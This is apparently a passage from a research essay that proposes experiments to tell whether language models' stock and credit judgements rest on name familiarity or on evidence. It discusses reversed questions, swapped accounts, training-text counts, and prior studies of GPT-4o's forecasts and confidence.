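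Masking also raised most of the risk scores that GPT-4o mini gave when Wu and colleagues asked it to score ten sources of credit risk separately. With simple masking, the scores for cash flow, debt and liquidity rose by three or four percentage points. A preference for familiar names could explain this, but so could the missing figures, since a company's claim to have plenty of cash is less reassuring without the amount.

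A change in the model's answer when the firm's name is hidden does not by itself show that the name biased it. Information about the firm from the model's training can be legitimate evidence, just as a loan officer would be right to consider that a customer nearly went bankrupt two years ago. But the model may also give that information too much weight.

Accuracy is a better guide to whether the model's knowledge of a firm helps. Including firms' names improved GPT-4o mini's forecasts of downgrades, but ChatGPT's knowledge of Chinese firms left its price forecasts too high.

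## Which tests could separate familiarity from evidence?

Nobody seems to have published a full set of such tests on firms, so the programme below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts on other things, such as rivers and skincare brands, and their results show where each test could go wrong. Most of the tests need a model whose token probabilities the experimenter can read, and one needs a model whose training text is public.

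### Asking which firm is worse

Barber and Odean studied attention by comparing what investors bought with what they sold. A similar test would ask a model which of two firms is the better investment and then, in a new conversation, which is the worse one. The answers should differ if they reflect the firms' quality, but a model that favors familiar names may give the same firm both times.

Let *q* be how much better the model judges firm A to be, and *f* the pull of A's name, both in log-odds. The log-odds of naming A are

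*q* + *f* when the question asks for the better firm, and

−*q* + *f* when it asks for the worse one.

Half the sum of the two log-odds is *f*, and half the difference is *q*. Suppose a model picks Alder Foods, the invented household name, over Tarn Valves with 80% probability when asked which firm is better, and with 60% probability when asked which is worse. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.405, so *f* is about 0.90 and *q* is about 0.49. Without the pull of the name, the model would prefer Alder with a probability of about 62%.

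If a firm's name doesn't affect the model's choice, the probabilities that the model picks that firm as the better one and as the worse one add up to 100%, for example 80% for better and 20% for worse. If only the name matters, the two probabilities are equal. The experimenter should ask each question with the firms in both orders and average the log-odds, because averaging the probabilities moves the result towards 50%.

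This test detects a tendency to name Alder, but not a favourable bias caused by Alder's fame. If a model rates Alder highly because its training data contained so much about the firm, it will call Alder better and Tarn worse, and that bias will be included in *q*. A small *f* therefore doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity.

The closest existing test used rivers, cities and other things with measurable sizes. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of two items was larger and also which was smaller. Accuracy tended to be lower when they asked for the smaller item, although the gap was negligible for Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the firm-size study. A bias towards famous names could explain the drop, since famous rivers tend to be long, but so could trouble with the word "smaller". Pairs in which the more famous item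 is the smaller one would help to separate these explanations, because a bias towards famous names should make models more accurate on those pairs when asked for the smaller item than for the larger one.

The test on firms could give a wrong result if a model misreads the question. A model that ignored the word "worse" would name Alder with 80% probability both times, and the formula would attribute its whole preference to *f* even though the model was judging quality. The experimenter should include reversed questions with known answers, such as which firm had the lower revenue, and exclude models that fail them.

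### Taking the content out of the question

Another way to measure a model's bias towards a name is to keep the question's form but remove its content, as in "Which company is the better N/A?" The model has nothing to judge, so if it favours Alder, it would probably do so on many other questions too. Unlike asking the model to repeat either ticker, this test also detects a bias that appears only when the model has to choose.

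If the model names Alder with 70% probability on the content-free question and 80% on the investment question, subtracting the log-odds leaves 0.54, which corresponds to a 63% preference for Alder. This is very close to the 62% from the reversed question. The agreement would make both estimates more believable because the two methods fail for different reasons. If the content-free question also gave 80%, the investment question would have added nothing to the model's preference for Alder.

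A model may read "the better N/A" as "the better company", in which case subtracting its answer would remove real judgement. The experimenter should use a dozen fillers such as "N/A" and report how much the result varies between them.

Abdallah and colleagues use a related method to correct for popularity. They treat each option's probability as the product of a popularity effect and the model's belief, then divide out the popularity effect. But they estimate that effect from Wikipedia page views and a small set of questions with known answers, so they assume that popularity causes the model's bias. A content-free question measures the bias whatever its cause. Simply warning the models about popular options raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.

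Open-ended requests allow a similar comparison. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand and, separately, to recommend one. The answers differed in 26 of 42 product categories. For running shoes, models named Nike but recommended Brooks. An experimenter could ask a chatbot to name any listed company and then to name one whose stock is worth buying. If the answers differ as much as they do for brands, familiarity alone can't explain the recommendations.

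A preference for large firms could also come from preference optimisation, rather than from familiarity or evidence. This late stage of training steers a model towards answers a judge has rated more highly. Parikh traced the recommendations through the training of three open models and found that they shifted by 11 to 24 points during this stage, even though its training examples hardly mentioned brands. Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the judges, which are themselves AI models. The tests on firms should therefore include versions of the same model from before and after this stage. If a preference for large firms appears only afterwards, the frequency of their names can't be the whole cause.

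### Finding firms that differ only in fame

Alder Foods and its little-known twin, Brack Ingredients, are invented, but an experimenter could look for similar pairs of real firms. The firms in each pair would be in the same industry and have similar size, debt, growth and price-to-earnings ratios, but one would have ten times as much news coverage as the other. A preference for the better-covered firms would support the familiarity explanation, while preferences that average about 50% would count against it.

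No match is perfect. A famous brand may let Alder charge more for its soup, which could justify a model's preference for Alder even if the benefit doesn't show up in this year's accounts. Good pairs will be rare among the largest firms, because nearly all of them are famous, so the test will be more informative for mid-sized firms than for Apple or Microsoft.

Tests with invented firms avoid the shortage of pairs. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in their brand names, one real and nine invented. They recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This shows that a name alone can decide a recommendation, but not how strong the preference is, because even a slight preference can decide every trial when nothing else differs. Favoring a brand known to exist could also be reasonable.

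To measure the effect of familiarity, the experimenter could improve the obscure firm's accounts until the model rates both firms equally. If Brack's earnings must grow by 9% a year to match Alder's at 5%, Alder's name is worth four percentage points of annual growth. A model that relied only on the accounts would rate the firms equally when their growth rates were equal.

### Counting names in the training text

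News coverage only approximates what a model has read. With a fully open model, researchers can count names in the training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) did this for other kinds of names, using Dolma, an open text collection associated with the OLMo models. It also applied the counts to Qwen2.5-7B, whose training text is private. An experimenter could count firms' names in the same way, first checking whether the counts predict OLMo's preferences and then whether they predict those of the Qwen models that Dimino and colleagues tested.

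A simple count of name matches would be too high for firms such as Target and Gap, whose names are ordinary words. The experimenter should check a sample of matches by hand and count documents that discuss a firm's business separately from those that only mention its name. If the model's confidence rises with passing mentions among otherwise similar firms, that is good evidence that the confidence reflects familiarity.

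Predicting how concentrated a model's recommendations should be also requires counts. According to *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), if frequency alone decided which brands a model recommended, its recommendations would be more concentrated than the brands' sizes. That may not hold for stocks. The firms that chatbots recommended to Carlin and colleagues had less news coverage for their size than the average firm. If training text follows the same pattern, a model guided by frequency would spread its recommendations across firms more evenly than market value is spread.

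The best test of cause and effect would change how often a firm's name appears in the training text. Chan and colleagues did this for countries, films and other names. For firms, an experimenter could train an open model further on thousands of documents that mention an obscure firm without giving any view of its prospects, such as lists of conference exhibitors. A second copy of the model would get the same documents with a different firm's name. If the first copy comes to prefer the firm named more often in its training text, familiarity has caused the preference.

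The added text has to be neutral. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Xingjian Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini on positive or negative invented financial news, then had them choose repeatedly between a stock and a bond. The copy trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the copy trained on bad news 34%. Even restaurant reviews had an effect, with the stock chosen 51% of the time after training on positive reviews and 42% after negative ones. Positive documents about an obscure firm could therefore make a model favor its shares more because of their tone alone.

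### Swapping names and accounts

In a crossed design, the experimenter pairs each firm with each set of accounts. One set is strong, with growing earnings and little debt, and the other is weak. In half the prompts, Alder has the strong accounts and Brack the weak ones, and in the other half they swap. Each time, the experimenter asks the model which firm is better and which is worse.

As before, let *e* be the effect of the accounts, *h* the model's opinion of Alder apart from the accounts, and *f* the effect of Alder's name. The table shows the log-odds of naming Alder in each case, with an invented result.

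| | Alder has the strong accounts | Brack has the strong accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Names Alder as better | *f* + *h* + *e* (85%) | *f* + *h* − *e* (52%) |
| Names Alder as worse | *f* − *h* − *e* (29%) | *f* − *h* + *e* (67%) |

The average of the four log-odds, *f*, is 0.41 here. Adding the log-odds in the top row, subtracting those in the bottom row and dividing by four gives *h* = 0.50. The same calculation along the diagonals gives *e* = 0.81. The accounts have the largest effect on this model's answers, but the answers also favour Alder independently of the accounts. The reversed question alone would have combined *h* and *e* in *q*.

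A positive *h* isn't necessarily a bias, because it may reflect what the model learned about Alder's decades of steady profits. The experimenter would need to estimate *h* for many firms and check whether, among firms with similar records, it is higher for those whose names appear more often.

The swap can fail if the accounts contradict what the model learned in training. A model trained on Alder's real revenue, for example, may discount the swapped accounts and rely on its training instead. That would shrink *e* most for famous firms and overstate how much familiarity matters when accounts are believable. Swapping only between firms in the same industry would help, as would giving ratios instead of dollar amounts and dating the accounts after the model's training data ends.

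*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) made a similar swap in text, exchanging names between passages from the earnings calls of Cadence and Synopsys, which both sell chip-design software. It suggests asking a model to guess each company, then revealing in stages that terms have been altered and interchanged, and recording how the guesses change. This could test whether a swap is convincing. Swapping also avoids one drawback of masking because the text still names a firm, although the name now supplies false context.

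Other details have to stay the same, including the source of the analysis. In an example from *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), the company's revenue, growth and price-to-earnings ratio were identical, but a model's verdict changed between "buy" and "hold" depending on whether the analysis came from JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog. If Alder's accounts carry a bank's name and Brack's don't, the test can't separate the effect of the firm's fame from the effect of the bank's.

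### Separating size, frequency and evidence

A regression can estimate how much each influence contributes across many firms at once:

*L* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × size + *b*<sub>2</sub> × frequency + *b*<sub>3</sub> × evidence + error.

Here *L* is a firm's average log-odds of winning its comparisons. Size is the logarithm of market capitalisation, and frequency is the logarithm of the name count. Evidence is a score based on measures that don't automatically grow with the firm, such as return on assets, earnings growth, debt relative to earnings, and price relative to earnings. If *b*<sub>2</sub> is clearly positive and *b*<sub>3</sub> is near zero, the model relies on familiarity. The reverse suggests that it relies on evidence. Both coefficients could also be positive.

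The overlap between size and fame makes the regression's estimate of *b*<sub>2</sub> less precise. If the other variables predict a share *R*² of the variation in frequency, *n* firms give about as precise an estimate as *n*(1 − *R*²) firms would if frequency were unrelated to those variables. With an *R*² of 0.8, 150 firms give only about the precision of 30.

A less obvious problem is that errors in the counts could easily lead a researcher to conclude that size has its own effect on the model's confidence when it has none. Suppose confidence depends only on frequency, which equals size plus a random term with a variance of 0.25. If the counts contain errors with the same variance, the regression will attribute half the effect to frequency and half to size.

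To deal with overlap, Lehmann and colleagues sorted pairs by whether the larger item was the more popular one, whether it came first, whether its name was associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model knew the right figures. They kept equal numbers of all 16 combinations. In this balanced set, models were roughly 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one, though the order of the names usually mattered more.

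Balancing firms in this way would shrink the sample. Two levels each of size, fame and financial strength give eight combinations, so if only three firms in the sample are large, obscure and strong, the balanced set can have at most 24 firms.

Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models for the underlying figures, such as each river's length. For the smallest models, a regression using only the surface cues predicted their choices better than their own figures did. The larger models' choices matched their figures more closely, especially when the figures were accurate. An experimenter could likewise ask a model for each firm's debt, profits and growth, then test whether those answers or the name counts better predict which firm it chooses. This test could identify choices based on the model's own figures, even when those figures are wrong. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering,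 their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, so the tests should cover both immediate and reasoned answers.

### Do models respond to attention shocks?

To test the effect of attention shocks, the experimenter has to put them in the prompt. The experimenter could give a model a list of 100 stocks under invented codes, with each stock's return from the previous day, and have it pick five to buy. The list should be long because Barber and Odean's explanation depends on investors having too many stocks to consider. The invented codes keep familiarity with the firms from affecting the picks.

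Let *r* be the previous day's return. The experimenter records how often the model picks each stock and fits the curve

interest = *a* + *br* + *cr*².

Individual investors bought after both sharp falls and sharp rises, so a model that behaved like them would produce a U-shaped curve, with a positive *c* and its lowest point, −*b*/(2*c*), among ordinary returns. A curve that only rose or only fell would suggest trend following or bargain hunting, respectively.

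The best existing evidence points to a rising line. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their expected return the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests in which people had ranked the same stocks. GPT-4o tended to rank recent winners highest and recent losers lowest, and the latest week counted more than ten times as much as the week before it. The stocks' returns actually tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse.

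When Chen, Green and colleagues separated gains from losses, GPT-4o's forecasts reacted most strongly to recent gains, while people's reacted more strongly to losses. Neither pattern is U-shaped, which would require forecasts to rise after large losses. The result was almost the same for returns dated after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memory is an unlikely explanation. It also persisted when the researchers added each firm's earnings, debt and price-to-earnings ratio to the prompt, and when they relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow. GPT-4o seems to expect recent trends in financial figures generally to continue.

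A ranking task doesn't settle whether models respond to attention shocks, because it forces the model to consider every stock. People in the contests also expected trends to continue, yet the brokerage customers in Barber and Odean's study bought heavily after sharp falls. Forecasts can rise with past returns while purchases are high after both large gains and large losses, so the test has to let the model choose from a long list of stocks.

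A model might also pick extreme stocks because large numbers stand out in a table. To test this, the experimenter should tell the model that it owns all 100 stocks and ask which five to sell. If it picks the extremes again, it is responding to the large numbers regardless of the request. Giving it only four stocks to sell from would better match the situation of a typical individual investor. Unusual trading volume would be a cleaner shock than a large return, because a stock that trades at eight times its normal volume without moving in price is noticeable but not obviously a better or worse investment.

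### Does confidence predict returns?

A model's confidence deserves more trust if its confident forecasts turn out better than its hesitant ones. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (*Out of the Black Box*, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and overnight news stories about single firms. They asked the model whether each story was good or bad for the share price and measured its "inner confidence", the distance between the probability of "good" and 50%. They then simulated buying stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news, holding each position for one trading day.

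The portfolio based on high-confidence answers earned 50% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.15. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary, and anything above 2 is unusually high. The low-confidence portfolio lost 10% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of −0.39, although this was not reliably different from zero. These figures ignore trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio that changes every day.

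If confidence only identified large firms, it should be less useful when the smallest firms are excluded. The table shows the Sharpe ratios after the researchers excluded them.

| Firms included | High confidence | Low confidence | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.15 | −0.39 | 4.24 |
| Market capitalisation above $100 million | 4.06 | 0.20 | 3.36 |
| Larger than the smallest fifth on the New York Stock Exchange | 2.42 | −1.48 | 2.04 |

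High-confidence forecasts did better in every row, so tiny firms don't account for the whole result. But each row mixes mid-sized firms with giants. The researchers split the high-confidence portfolio in half by firm size, and its Sharpe ratio was 5.02 for the smaller firms and 2.35 for the larger ones. The ratio was also higher for firms with less news coverage. So the forecasts performed better where familiarity was probably lower, perhaps because other traders are slower to react to news about small firms. Neither comparison shows how high- and low-confidence forecasts differ among large firms alone.

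All these results come from after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. The pattern was similar in the year before, with Sharpe ratios of 6.49 and 0.34. Kong and colleagues point out that stated cutoffs are not fully reliable, because models sometimes contain information about later events. But when Chen, Didisheim and Somoza asked GPT-4o to recall past returns of stock indices, its confidence was far higher when its recall was correct. If memorized information had helped it judge the news, its confidence should have been higher before the cutoff, but it was not, even for the largest and most heavily covered firms.

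This is good evidence that a model's confidence can reflect the evidence in its prompt. But it concerns answer confidence about a supplied news story, so we can infer little from it about preference confidence when the prompt contains only two names. The researchers' analysis of what raises confidence also compares each firm only with itself, so it can't show whether GPT-4o is generally more confident about famous firms.

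A direct test would group firms by size and name count, then compare the model's confident choices with its hesitant ones within each group. If confidence comes from evidence, the confident choices should do better than the hesitant ones in the same group. If it comes from familiarity, confidence will be higher in the groups of famous firms, but the model's choices there will be no more accurate. The sample has to include firms that later failed, since leaving them out would make obscure firms look like better investments than they were.

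Such a test needs about 400 independent comparisons for a success rate of 55% to be two standard errors above chance, and comparisons between stocks that rise and fall together are not independent. A year in which large firms happen to do well could also make a model that only favors well-known names appear skilled.

Forecast ranges would test answer confidence more quickly. In another experiment, Chen, Green and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ranges that should contain a stock's next monthly return 80% of the time, but they contained it only 69% of the time. The stocks were unnamed, so familiarity played no part. Repeating the experiment with names would show whether the ranges become narrower for famous firms and, if so, whether they contain the actual return less often.

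The experimenter should measure confidence from token probabilities where possible. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza selected forecasts by the confidence GPT-4o stated in words, the portfolio did no better than one that used every forecast. GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 0.8 more than a third of the time. For the same news story, it stated higher confidence when it happened to answer "good" than when it answered "bad".

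### Recording forecasts as well as choices

A model's choice and its forecast can respond differently to the same influence. In Zheng's main experiment, eight GPT models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the models had to infer which kind they had from its results. Before each choice, they were told that an image was unrelated to the investment and then described the memories it brought to mind.

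Positive images made the models choose the stock more often. Zheng ranks the images from most negative to most positive and estimates an increase of 1.68 percentage points for each tenth of the ranking. Zheng puts the total effect at 16.8 points, but going from the bottom tenth to the top is only nine steps, so about 15 points is more accurate. The models' estimates of the probability that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct value. The stock was worth choosing only if that probability was above 80%, but the models often chose it at lower probabilities.

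The cheerful images changed the models' choices but barely changed their probabilities, so a researcher who recorded only the choices might have concluded that the images made the models optimistic about the stock. A famous name could have the same effect. A model might name Alder as the better investment with 80% probability while forecasting the same return for Alder and Brack. In that case, the model favours Alder without forecasting a higher return. If the name also raises the forecast for Alder, the experimenter can check that forecast against the actual return. Asking separately about risk would show whether the model chooses Alder because it rates the shares as safer.

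The gap between choices and forecasts may also depend partly on how recently the model saw the image. In the main experiment, the models gave their probabilities after choosing and seeing the result, but when Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, positive images raised it slightly. The images' effect on choices was weaker in the GPT-5 models. In a test on firms, the experimenter should ask for the choice and the forecast in separate conversations, each directly after the firms' names, so that the names have the same chance to affect both.
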